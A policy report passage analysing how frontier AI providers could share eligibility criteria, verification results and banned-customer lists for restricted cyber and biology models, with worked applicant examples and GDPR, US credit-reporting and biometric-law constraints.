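A security firm that wants restricted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has to apply to each company separately, though much of the information it sends is the same. Providers could reduce this repetition by agreeing on common evidence, so that they all accept the same documents as proof of the same facts but each still decides whether to grant access. Or they could adopt common decisions, so that one provider's approval or refusal applies at all of them.

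OpenAI already separates gathering evidence about an applicant from deciding whether it is eligible. According to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation first completes a business check with Persona, and OpenAI then runs its own eligibility and suitability checks. Another provider could accept the result of Persona's check without accepting OpenAI's judgement of the applicant.

### Seven parts of eligibility

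Eligibility for a sensitive capability combines seven things, and providers could standardise some of them much further than others.

| Part | What providers could make common | What each provider would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Accepted documents, assurance level and method of calculating ownership | Apply its own regional rules |
| Professional standing | A list of accepted accreditations, certificates and public records | Judge applicants who have none of them |
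| Authorisation for the work | A standard form naming the system, its owner and the dates | Watch whether the work stays within the permission |
| Account security | Minimum rules for sign-in, keys and networks | Check the settings on its own service |
| Insider-risk controls | The wording of declarations, and one audit of them | Decide what a very small organisation may do instead |
| Acceptable purpose | Definitions of activities such as malware analysis | Decide which activities its model may help with |
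| Judgement of risk | A list of factors | Weigh them against its own model and safeguards |

Providers could easily share criteria based on professional standing, because outside bodies issue the proof. But some of the accreditations that Anthropic accepts are national. CHECK is a British government scheme, and FedRAMP is an American one. A common list would need to include equivalents from other countries. Otherwise, a good firm in Kenya would have fewer ways to qualify than a British or American firm, and would face that disadvantage with every provider that used the list.

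Authorisation changes with each job. A penetration tester who has permission to attack a bank's website in March may have none in April, so a provider can't confirm authorisation for future jobs when a customer applies. A standard form would still be useful later, because a provider that became suspicious could compare the systems listed on the form with those the customer attacked.

Providers could adopt identical rules on account security, but each would have to run its own checks, because a hardware key registered with OpenAI doesn't protect an Anthropic account. Their current rules also differ, as OpenAI requires organisations in its Red tier to use single sign-on, a company-run login for all their services, while Anthropic requires it only for Specialized Access.

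Providers could share a definition of an activity and still disagree about whether to allow it. Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks in every tier. The terms in an August 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Cyber* also list these attacks as abuse, but they exempt authorised security testing that doesn't enable real-world harm. A denial-of-service test that a client had ordered might therefore be acceptable to OpenAI but not to Anthropic.

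### Three applicants for cyber access

Three hypothetical applicants show where the published rules lead to different results. The first is a penetration-testing firm in Portugal with three staff, two of whom are testers with certificates in offensive security. The firm registered two years ago, describes its services on its website and has a recent client reference. The second is an independent bug hunter in a country where OpenAI can't verify people for Daybreak but Anthropic offers its service. The third is a six-person hospital security team that defends the network and hires outsiders to test it.

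| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | Might qualify for Red, but probably needs a partner agreement to serve clients | Meets the evidence rule for Red Team Access; needs a second approval to serve clients | Outside the named priority groups |
| Bug hunter | Refused | Likely to get Defense Access | No published route for individuals |
| Hospital team | Good candidate for Blue | Good candidate for Defense Access; unlikely to get Red Team Access | In a priority group |

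The testing firm has the evidence Anthropic wants, but it must also attest to security controls that suit a larger company. These include background checks, which the staff of a three-person firm would have to arrange on one another. While Anthropic reviewed the Red Team application, the firm could use Defense Access if it qualified for that tier. It would then have to register its testing as a managed service before using Claude for any client.

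OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to this firm. OpenAI describes Red as suitable for penetration testing and lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. But its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", which is all the firm sells. OpenAI's cyber terms contain the same duty to cover third-party claims as its biology terms, and also remove the usual limits on the customer's liability. A bank could absorb such a claim, but a claim over one stolen login might bankrupt a three-person firm. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic fully agreed about the testers' skill and honesty, the firm would still face different conditions because the companies treat work for clients differently.

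OpenAI refused the bug hunter because of their country, not their conduct. It says that it can't approve accounts for which Daybreak is unavailable, and that their holders can still use ChatGPT. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as internal use, so the hunter would need only the basic approval for Defense Access. If OpenAI excludes the country because it can't check local documents, accepting Anthropic's identity check might solve the problem, but it wouldn't if the reason is legal. If providers adopted OpenAI's rule as a common standard, the hunter would lose the access that Anthropic now offers.

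The hospital is a strong candidate for access because an attack on it could harm many people. Google DeepMind lists healthcare providers among its high-priority defenders, but the hospital would have to be a Google Cloud customer or become one. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations to apply for subsidised access but does not guarantee it.

The hospital would not qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier because it has no offensive team of its own. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. The hospital may therefore depend on firms like the Portuguese one qualifying, so criteria that exclude small testers also reduce the protection available to their clients.

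### A university virology laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory wants help designing a vaccine against a dangerous virus. Before it can use OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions, someone with authority to act for the university must apply. The head of the laboratory may not have that authority, because the terms require the university to cover certain legal claims. The university's legal office could take longer to approve the terms than OpenAI takes to review the science.

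Most of the university's evidence could serve any provider. The university could show its legal identity, its channel for reporting misconduct, its controls on insiders and the name of the person responsible for them. OpenAI asks about all of these for its general biology programme and about much the same things on the separate form for GPT-Rosalind, so the university may have to supply the same evidence twice to one company. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also lists biosafety controls among the factors the company considers, and the university's biosafety officer could describe these once for all providers.

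The laboratory's purpose is harder to judge. Its scientists may want to know how the virus escapes existing antibodies, and that knowledge would help someone design a better vaccine or a virus that evades one. Two providers could read the same grant document and biosafety approval and reasonably disagree about how much of the project to approve. A provider whose model mostly explains published research might approve all of it, while one whose model can design working viral proteins might approve only part.

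Common decisions would also raise a confidentiality problem. OpenAI's approval covers only the activities described in the application, so another provider would have to read the application to know what OpenAI had approved. That could mean sending unpublished research plans to several companies, including some whose models the laboratory never intended to use.

### Proposals for public criteria

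Most published proposals concern early access to the strongest cyber models. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a paper by four employees of the US telecommunications company Comcast that calls for "Responsible Advanced Access". Their model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw gives the affected organisation time to repair it before publishing. They want a public framework to answer five questions:

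- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order do organisations get access?
- Who convenes and coordinates them?
- Who defines the rules, including the penalties for misuse?

The paper's eligibility criteria favour organisations whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology makes them likely to find important flaws. Participants would handle the model securely and share what they learned with their peers. Comcast could benefit from these criteria because it runs communications networks. But the paper is right that no AI company knows all the software used in power stations, factories and telephone networks, so a company that picks partners by itself may leave out a whole sector.

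The comparison with vulnerability disclosure is less helpful for deciding who should qualify. Disclosure deals with one flaw at a time, and the risk falls once the vendor releases a patch. A customer with access to a cyber model can keep finding new flaws, so the rules also have to cover what the customer does months after gaining access.

A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes actual criteria. It responds to US Executive Order 14409, under which participating developers give the government up to 30 days with certain advanced models before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order doesn't define who can be a partner. The memo recommends that NIST publish criteria after a public comment period, in consultation with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency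 (CISA). They might require a partner to:

- have contributed significantly to a critical infrastructure sector and have a specific use for the model;
- be able to protect its access;
- produce a security benefit that matches the commercial advantage it gains;
- oversee and log its use of the model.

An organisation that is a developer's customer could still be chosen, but not because it is a customer. Partners would also be re-evaluated periodically. The memo estimates that writing the criteria would take a team of five to ten at NIST and cost $2.5 million, and that revising and monitoring them may cost under $1 million a year.

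The memo cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a cautionary example. CISA set it up in 2021 without publishing clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later told it to clarify how organisations could join. This is a good reason to publish criteria, though it doesn't show that published criteria would select better members. Matching security benefit to commercial advantage would be especially difficult. A hospital would pass easily because it gains little commercially, but for a security vendor, someone would have to compare future sales with the attacks prevented.

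*Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes "differential access", which means giving defenders capabilities earlier or more fully than other people. A developer would start with the model's capabilities, promoting lower-risk ones widely, managing the distribution of medium-risk ones, and denying the most dangerous ones to everyone except selected defenders. It would select defenders by rating how securely each organisation can use the capability and how much society or the cybersecurity field depends on that organisation. IAPS wants governments to support this with standard datasets, testing methods, technical guidance and incentives for developers.

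The two ratings can conflict. The hospital is critical but may not have the staff to secure a powerful model, a weakness IAPS sees in hospitals and utilities. The testing firm is probably better at security, but its closure would affect few people. Two providers could agree on both applicants' ratings and still choose differently because they weighed the ratings differently.

The proposals also differ on who counts as a defender. IAPS includes security researchers, so the bug hunter might qualify. Under the Federation of American Scientists' criteria, the bug hunter would have to show a significant contribution to critical infrastructure, which is difficult for someone who mostly finds flaws in shopping websites. The hospital would qualify under all three proposals, so it is a poor case for testing them.

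### Arguments for and against common criteria

Common criteria would save honest applicants time, and small organisations would gain most because they have no compliance department to prepare each application. If providers set out their criteria under the same headings, gaps would also be easier to see. In July 2026 Google had published no selection criteria for its restricted cyber model, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Google's current rules still don't state the standard an applicant has to meet.

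The main objection is that similar tiers can carry different risks. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its restricted Mythos models, while OpenAI's Blue tier doesn't loosen the safeguards on the company's newest general models. What a tier permits can also change with each new release, so an agreement to treat Blue and Defense Access as equivalent might be reasonable when it is made but unsafe a month later.

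Public criteria also help dishonest applicants prepare. A criminal group that read Anthropic's rules for small firms could buy a company more than a year old, hire two certified testers and obtain a reference from an accomplice. Under common criteria, it could use the same false evidence with every provider. As in biology, the best defence is to ask for proofs that are hard to fake. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a certificate issuer's page, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. Providers could publish the list of proofs they accept but keep their fraud-detection methods private.

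If providers made common decisions about applicants, their mistakes would have different effects. Suppose each of three providers wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants and wrongly approves 5% of dangerous ones, and every applicant tries all three.

| | Three independent decisions | One common decision |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicant refused by at least one provider | 27% | 10% |
| Honest applicant refused by all three | 0.1% | 10% |
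| Dangerous applicant approved by at least one provider | 14% | 5% |
| Dangerous applicant approved by all three | 0.01% | 5% |

With a common decision, all three companies would refuse more of the dangerous applicants. But they would also all refuse 100 times as many honest applicants, and each dangerous applicant who got through would gain access to all three companies' models. Common evidence with separate decisions would give results between the two columns. A good forgery may fool every company, but their reviewers can still notice different problems. This approach seems better for sensitive capabilities, where the providers' models and safeguards differ most.

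### Notice, reasons and appeal

A refused applicant needs to know what went wrong, but OpenAI doesn't explain individual verification decisions. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant in South Korea described many failed attempts to photograph a national ID card. The applicant then obtained a passport with a chip, but OpenAI's system blocked them from starting another check. They said support staff couldn't share the criteria for the block. OpenAI may have had a good reason, but the applicant couldn't tell whether they were under suspicion or had just taken bad photographs.

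Anthropic emails applicants its decision or a request for more information. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days and keep any lower tier they qualified for. Reapplying works well for a firm that forgot a document, but it is less useful to one that sent everything and thinks the reviewer was wrong, because Anthropic doesn't promise on its programme page that a different reviewer will assess the new application.

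Both companies can also withdraw access later, largely at their own discretion. A provider must be able to cut off an attacker at once, but it could explain the decision and hear an appeal afterwards.

A common standard for refusals could require providers to say which eligibility requirement an applicant didn't meet, and to distinguish missing evidence and unsupported locations from suspected fraud. OpenAI already publishes common reasons for failing its ordinary organisation check, such as an expired document or details that don't match. Telling an applicant which of these applied would reveal little about how OpenAI detects forgeries. If a provider suspected fraud, it could withhold the details and have someone who hadn't worked on the case review it. If a decision proved mistaken, any provider that had relied on it would also need the correction.

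Appeals would be essential if providers shared decisions. In the example above, appeals that corrected 80% of wrongful refusals would reduce the share of honest applicants excluded everywhere from 10% to 2%, which is still 20 times the share under independent decisions. Dangerous applicants would appeal too, and if reviewers mistakenly reversed 10% of the correct refusals, the share of dangerous applicants who got in would rise from 5% to 14.5%, about the same as with three independent decisions. Reviewers would therefore need new evidence before reversing a refusal.

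### Comparing the strength of safeguards

How much a provider should ask of an applicant depends on what the model can do and which safeguards remain after approval. Providers have no agreed way to compare safeguards, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. The report recommends that companies test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and publish the results for each category of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Companies would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards, because a bypass is less dangerous if it also ruins the model's answers.

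The report calls for separate results for each major way of offering a model, because safeguards can differ between access tiers and platforms. Suppose two providers offer equally capable models to vetted biologists. On the same set of dangerous requests, provider A's tier blocks 95% and provider B's blocks 40%. A might reasonably admit the virology laboratory after checking the university and its controls on staff. B should also check the project and the individual users. Identical entry conditions would be needlessly strict at A or too weak at B, and neither company could tell which without comparable test results.

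With such results, providers could agree on entry conditions for each combination of capability and protection instead of for each company's tiers. The GovAI report sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several measurements to indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* classifies the AI system by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, its intended use and its demonstrated safety, and places it in the highest tier that any of these indicates. Under this proposal, an independent body would define the tiers so that a label meant the same thing at every company.

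Existing tests would be least informative for vetted customers. They mostly measure safeguards on the model, which trusted access deliberately loosens, and the GovAI report says they don't cover all the other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. The report recommends extra oversight where a programme relaxes the model's restrictions, but its framework for measuring all the protections together is preliminary and covers only biology. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, deals with misuse safeguards more generally, but cyber programmes would still need their own benchmarks.

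Safeguard ratings would also change over time. The GovAI report recommends that companies reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge, such as a previously unknown bypass. If a bypass lowered the rating of the virology laboratory's tier, the laboratory might no longer meet the entry conditions, even though nothing about it had changed. Providers would have to decide whether to suspend such customers, give them time to supply more evidence, or monitor them more closely until engineers repaired the safeguard.

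## Can providers share the names of banned customers?

If one provider bans a customer for planning an attack, that customer can open an ordinary account with another provider, which may have no reason to look closely. A shared exclusion list, a record of banned or high-risk customers that several providers can consult, would give the second provider a reason to do so. The largest American providers already exchange some information about attackers, but none has announced a common list of banned customers.

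### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include the company behind Grok or any Chinese developer.

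The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** ways to get past a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its refusals), or to corrupt its training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including information about the people responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern:** what models can do to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or without human control.

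Most information about banned customers would fall under "threats", but the definition doesn't clearly cover every case. For example, the person who used Claude to write batches of posts praising a Kenyan minister misused the model without breaking into anything.

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The nine permitted uses include profiling threat actors, detecting potential misuse, testing models and planning for incidents, but not deciding whether to accept a customer. A member could probably use a tip to investigate an account and then ban it based on the findings, but checking every new applicant against a list of names would be hard to justify under these terms.

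The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use cyber and biology prompts. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Distillation campaigns use thousands of fraudulent accounts, so the companies may well be sharing account details.

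The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* says that most of the shared material doesn't relate to individuals, but that it may include personal data "in limited circumstances". Its examples are online identifiers, prompts and answers, and the time and technical context of suspected misuse. The notice doesn't mention customers' passports or selfies, and it sets no fixed period for deleting the data.

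The Forum hasn't published how many customers its members have reported to one another, how often a tip led to a ban, or whether anyone banned after a tip found out why. Some tips may also bypass the Forum. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its 2026 cases with industry partners "where appropriate", but doesn't say which cases or partners.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership and is exploring exchanges with governments. Including more companies would make it harder for a banned customer to find one that hasn't heard of them, but it would also give more companies access to sensitive information. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, asked the US Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Meserole did not raise privacy law there, although it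 is the main obstacle to sharing names in Europe.

### Whether an entry is personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to American providers that offer their services to people in the EU. Suppose provider A bans a freelance penetration tester in Lyon because she appeared to be attacking a hospital. A doesn't know that the hospital had hired her, and it wants to warn provider B.

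The GDPR protects information about an identified or identifiable person, so it covers a banned customer's name, email address and passport number. A provider could instead share a code that stands for the customer, a technique called pseudonymisation. Whether the code is still personal data depends partly on who holds it, as the EU's highest court explained in 2025.

That case began after the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body responsible for failing banks, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It then passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without having told the authors that it would. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the ruling:

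- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in all cases. If the recipient can't work out who the people are, it may not be personal data for that recipient.
- The Board's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and depended on whether the Board could identify them. It had to tell them about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could.

The court sent the case back to the lower court (Official Journal of the EU, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The ruling interprets a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data identically, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

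The ruling helps providers least when an entry on an exclusion list matches one of their customers, which is when they most need it. If B can't trace an entry to anyone, the GDPR may not apply to B's copy of it. But the list exists so that B can recognise its own customers, and once the tester's code matches an account, B knows who she is. Provider A, which always knew who she was, must tell customers about such sharing in advance, even if it sends only codes.

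The European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data in November 2025, partly in response to this ruling, as the privacy association IAPP reported. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Member states rejected the change, and their negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament hasn't settled its position. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that talks there had paused because the largest party group was divided. Providers therefore have to plan for the current definition.

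### A lawful reason to share

A company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. Consent would rarely work for an exclusion list, since a criminal would refuse it or withdraw it. The most plausible ground is legitimate interests, on which the Forum also says it may rely. A provider using it has to show three things:

1. It or somebody else has a genuine interest in the processing. The GDPR's preamble recognises preventing fraud and protecting networks as such interests.
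2. The processing is necessary, so no less intrusive method would work about as well.
3. The interests and rights of the person concerned don't outweigh that interest.

The balance depends heavily on the reason for the ban. If a customer repeatedly tried to get help making a virus more transmissible, the possible harm is enormous, and a warning to other providers is easy to justify. A warning would probably not be justified for a customer banned for abusing a chatbot. A customer who hid their location to get around a regional rule is a harder case, because B may have a similar rule but can check locations itself. A list of every banned customer would therefore be much harder to defend than a list restricted to a few serious kinds of misuse.

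The GDPR also limits the reuse of data for new purposes. Anthropic tells customers that the data from an identity check stays between them, Anthropic and its verification company unless the law compels disclosure. Sending passport numbers to OpenAI would break that promise. Anthropic could change its notice for future customers, but to share documents it already holds, it would have to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

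### Faces and suspected crimes

Some data, such as biometric data, has stricter rules. A face template, the measurements that software uses to recognise a face, counts as biometric data when a company uses it to identify someone. Legitimate interests alone don't permit this. The company also needs an exception such as explicit consent or a specific law, and consent isn't freely given if refusing means losing the service. White reports that member states want to allow more use of sensitive data for biometric verification. Verification normally means comparing a face with one claimed identity, so the change might not cover searching for that face in a list of banned people.

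Private companies may process information about criminal offences only where EU or national law authorises them to and provides safeguards. Countries differ on how they treat a company's suspicion that someone has committed an offence. In the Netherlands, for example, companies generally need a permit from the data-protection authority to share a blacklist of suspected offenders outside their corporate group.

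This makes it risky to state why someone is on the list. A provider that marks the tester in Lyon's entry "attempted computer intrusion" is accusing the tester of a crime. Leaving out the reason might not avoid the restriction if everyone knows the list contains only suspected criminals. Without the reason, B also couldn't judge whether the ban matters.

### Notice, objection and erasure

When Provider A collects customers' data, it must tell them who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient will. Provider B, which gets the tester's details from A, normally has to tell her within a month that it has them. B can delay or withhold this notice if giving it would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, for instance by alerting someone under investigation. That exception is reasonable for a bioweapons inquiry lasting several weeks, but a permanent list kept secret from everyone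 on it would be hard to justify.

Once the tester knows about the entry, she can ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected. If she says the entry is inaccurate, she can require A to restrict use of the entry while it checks. She can also object to the processing, and A must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests. If it can't, she can have the entry erased. When A corrects or erases an entry, it must tell every company that received it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

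These rights would be hard to use if providers exchanged tips informally. If A told five companies about the tester by email and kept no record, it couldn't reliably send all of them the correction. A formal list with a log of recipients would make mistakes easier to undo, although it would also spread them faster.

### Automated refusals

The GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A ban might have a significant enough effect on a freelance tester who needs the tool for paid work, but probably not on someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays.

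A company can't always avoid this rule by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans, and argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if a list operator's software rated customers as dangerous and providers almost always refused them, the operator would be making automated decisions. The operator would also need an exception to the rule, and it has no contract with those customers.

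If a person at A investigated the tester before listing her, the SCHUFA ruling would matter less for the operator. But B would still be making an automated decision if its software rejected everyone on the list. To avoid this, B would need a reviewer with the authority and information to disagree. The Commission had proposed changes to these rules. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise among member states appeared to have dropped those changes.

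Sending the list from Europe to the Forum adds another requirement, because the Forum is based in the United States and mainly uses data centres there. The Forum says it protects data it receives from Europe through approved mechanisms such as standard contractual clauses, which are terms written by the Commission. These clauses permit a transfer only if the sharing is already lawful.

### British and American rules

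British law began as a copy of the GDPR but is now more favourable to exclusion lists. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company processing personal data to detect or prevent crime no longer has to weigh its interest against the person's, though it must still show that the processing is necessary. It can't rely on this exemption for significant decisions made solely by software. British law treats allegations as criminal-offence data, but it specifically provides for sharing such data through anti-fraud organisations.

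Cifas, one of these organisations, runs a database in which British banks and other companies record suspected fraud. Members need clear evidence to file a record, and they may not refuse an application solely because of one. AI providers could copy both rules. But fraud is a fairly well-defined crime, and many bans from AI services are for conduct that isn't criminal.

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply to a list of individuals. It covers organisations that regularly assemble information about consumers for others to use in deciding on credit, insurance, jobs and certain other transactions. It can also cover those that do this on a cooperative, non-profit basis, so not charging for an exclusion list wouldn't by itself exempt the operator. Whether the Act covers access to an AI model would depend on how providers used the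 list. A customer seeking an ordinary personal account has a stronger claim to its protection than a company applying for a cyber tier.

If the Act did apply, the list's operator would have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy and generally investigate disputes within 30 days. A provider that refused someone because of the list would have to tell them so and name the operator. The Act excludes a company's reports about its own dealings with a consumer, so one provider could tell another about its experience with a customer at less legal risk than a central body could pool the experiences of six companies.

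Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, one of the strictest American laws on face data, requires a company to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and separate consent for most disclosures. The company must destroy the data once it has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. A lasting list of banned faces would be almost impossible to reconcile with these rules. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so negligently sharing the face scans of 50,000 Illinois residents in violation of the law could cost a company $50 million.

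### Accuracy in a very large population

Even a lawful list could do a lot of harm through mistakes, because dangerous customers are rare. Suppose a group of providers has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to dangerous people. Their software detects 99% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
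| Flagged | 990 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,001 |

The software would flag 990 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 9% of its flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about one harmless account in 10,000.

Human review helps, but one round may not be enough. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves about 940 dangerous accounts and 1,000 harmless ones, so just over half of the people on the list still wouldn't belong there. If a second provider then reviewed each case using its own evidence and making errors at the same rates, about 890 dangerous accounts and 100 harmless ones would remain, and 90% of the entries would be right. The second review would achieve much less if the second provider's reviewers mostly trusted the first provider's conclusion.

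The same software's flags would be correct far more often among applicants for a restricted model if a larger share of them were dangerous. If 20 of 2,000 applicants were dangerous, it would flag about 20 people correctly and two wrongly. Providers therefore have a better case for checking a list when someone applies for a sensitive capability than when someone opens an ordinary account.

Matching customers against a shared ban list can also flag the wrong person. Two people can share a name and date of birth, and phone companies reassign numbers. Even if every ban was justified, face searches that barely met NIST's limit could add 10,000 false matches across 10 million customers.

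### Five ways to share less than a name

Providers could share only **technical indicators**, such as the text of a jailbreak, a piece of malware or the address of a server used by an illicit reseller. The Forum already does something close to this. Most indicators don't name anyone, though an internet address can be personal data if a company can link it to someone. An address can also be misleading, because hundreds of students may share one at a university. Indicators work best against networks that reuse their equipment, and poorly against a person who starts again with a new laptop.

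A list of banned organisations would largely avoid the GDPR and the American credit-reporting law, because both protect individuals rather than companies. Providers could also match companies by registration number, which is more reliable than matching by name. But directors' names are still personal data, and a one-person company may be impossible to separate from its owner. The list would do little to stop individuals or people willing to register a new company.

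Providers could replace names and numbers with **hashed identifiers**, similar to those OpenRouter sends with its customers' requests. The same identifier always gives the same hash, so providers could compare lists of hashes. But simple hashes can be reversed by guessing. France has only about 200 million possible mobile numbers, so a computer testing a million a second could find the number behind a simple hash in just over three minutes. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but anyone who holds the key can still try. Matching exact hashes also fails when a name is spelled differently, such as "Müller" and "Mueller", or when a customer uses another phone.

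**Private matching** reveals only the overlap between two lists. If provider A holds the list of banned customers and B wants to check its own customers, one method works like this:

1. B turns each customer's identifier y into a number H(y), raises it to a secret power b, and sends the results to A.
2. A raises each result to its own secret power a, and returns them in the same order. It also sends its banned customers' identifiers in the form H(x)ᵃ, in random order.
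3. B raises A's entries to the power b and looks for values that appear in both sets.

The order of the powers makes no difference, so H(x)ᵃᵇ equals H(y)ᵇᵃ when x and y are the same identifier. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes the secret powers impractical to work out. If both companies follow the procedure, B learns which of its customers A has banned and how long A's list is, but not who else is on it. A learns only how many customers B checked. The method protects people who never went to B, but a wrongful ban still produces a match. B could also add people who aren't its customers to its list to find out whether A had banned them, so A would need to limit and audit the searches.

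Finally, A could send a **referral** that triggers a fresh review instead of a ban. OpenAI's tip about repeat offenders worked roughly this way, since Anthropic investigated and found the Kenyan posts itself. A referral still contains personal data and may accuse someone of a crime, but it makes an automated refusal much less likely and gives B a chance to notice a mistake by A. At half an hour each, reviewing all 11,000 flags in the example would take three full-time reviewers about a year, which a large provider could easily afford.

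| Design | Legal problems it reduces | Accuracy problems it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators only | Most personal, biometric and criminal-offence data | Confusing people with the same name | Shared addresses; offenders with new equipment |
| Organisations only | Most GDPR and credit-reporting duties | Confusing similar names, if entries use registration numbers | Individuals, shell companies and one-person firms |
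| Hashed identifiers | Some exposure if the list leaks | Few; exact matching avoids loose name matches | Guessable numbers; personal data once an entry matches |
| Private matching | Disclosure of people who aren't B's customers | None | Wrongful bans; notice and a lawful reason for each match |
| Referral with fresh review | Solely automated decisions | Wrongful bans, if B uses its own evidence | Personal and criminal-offence data; reviewers who defer to A |

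The most promising arrangement combines private matching with referrals, and covers only bans for a few serious kinds of misuse. Matching would keep most of the list hidden, and reviewing the referrals would catch some of the mistakes that matching can't. Each entry should have an expiry date, and the provider that issued the ban should keep the evidence so that it can answer a challenge. Providers would still need national authorisation where the law treats their suspicions as criminal-offence data, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to do with a match.

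Under this arrangement, B would learn that the tester in Lyon matched an entry for suspected computer intrusion. B's reviewer would look at her activity and ask whether she had permission to test the hospital. She could send the hospital's signed authorisation and keep her account, and B would tell A about A's mistake. A would then have to correct the entry and notify any other provider that had received it.

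## Reusable credentials and shared verification vendors

Most customers pass their checks but have to repeat them with each new provider. To avoid this, several providers could hire the same verification vendor and let it reuse a customer's result. Alternatively, the customer could carry a reusable credential, a digitally signed proof that any provider can verify for itself.

### One vendor, separate files

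OpenAI and Anthropic already use the same vendor, Persona, for identity checks. According to a Persona case study, OpenAI also screens new sign-ups against sanctions lists with Persona's software, which handles more than 99% of sign-ups automatically.

Two providers that use the same vendor may still run different checks. OpenAI adjusted what counts as a match with a sanctioned person, which reduced matches by over 40%. Many of the matches that disappeared were probably just people with similar names, but the case study doesn't report whether any real matches disappeared too. Persona can also read a passport's chip, according to its *Controller Privacy Policy*, but it doesn't collect the same evidence in every check. A provider told only that a customer "passed Persona" wouldn't know which evidence Persona had examined or how strict the settings were.

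Persona can't simply pass OpenAI's verification results to Anthropic. Data-protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Anthropic is the controller for its customers' verification data, although Persona holds the IDs and selfies. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* describes the same relationship with its clients generally, so OpenAI is presumably the controller for its customers' data. Persona may therefore hold two files on a tester who has verified with both companies. Depending on the client's instructions, it can keep scans of a person's face for up to three years after their last contact with Persona.

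Persona sells three products that would allow a result to be reused:

- **Persona Connect** lets one company send a customer's verification to another with the customer's consent. As Leonard (2025) explains in *Introducing Persona Connect*, the second company can receive the document images as well as the result, and can run the check again under its own rules.
- **Persona Wallet** stores the customer's details in an encrypted account. The customer decides whether to send some of them to another company that uses Persona.
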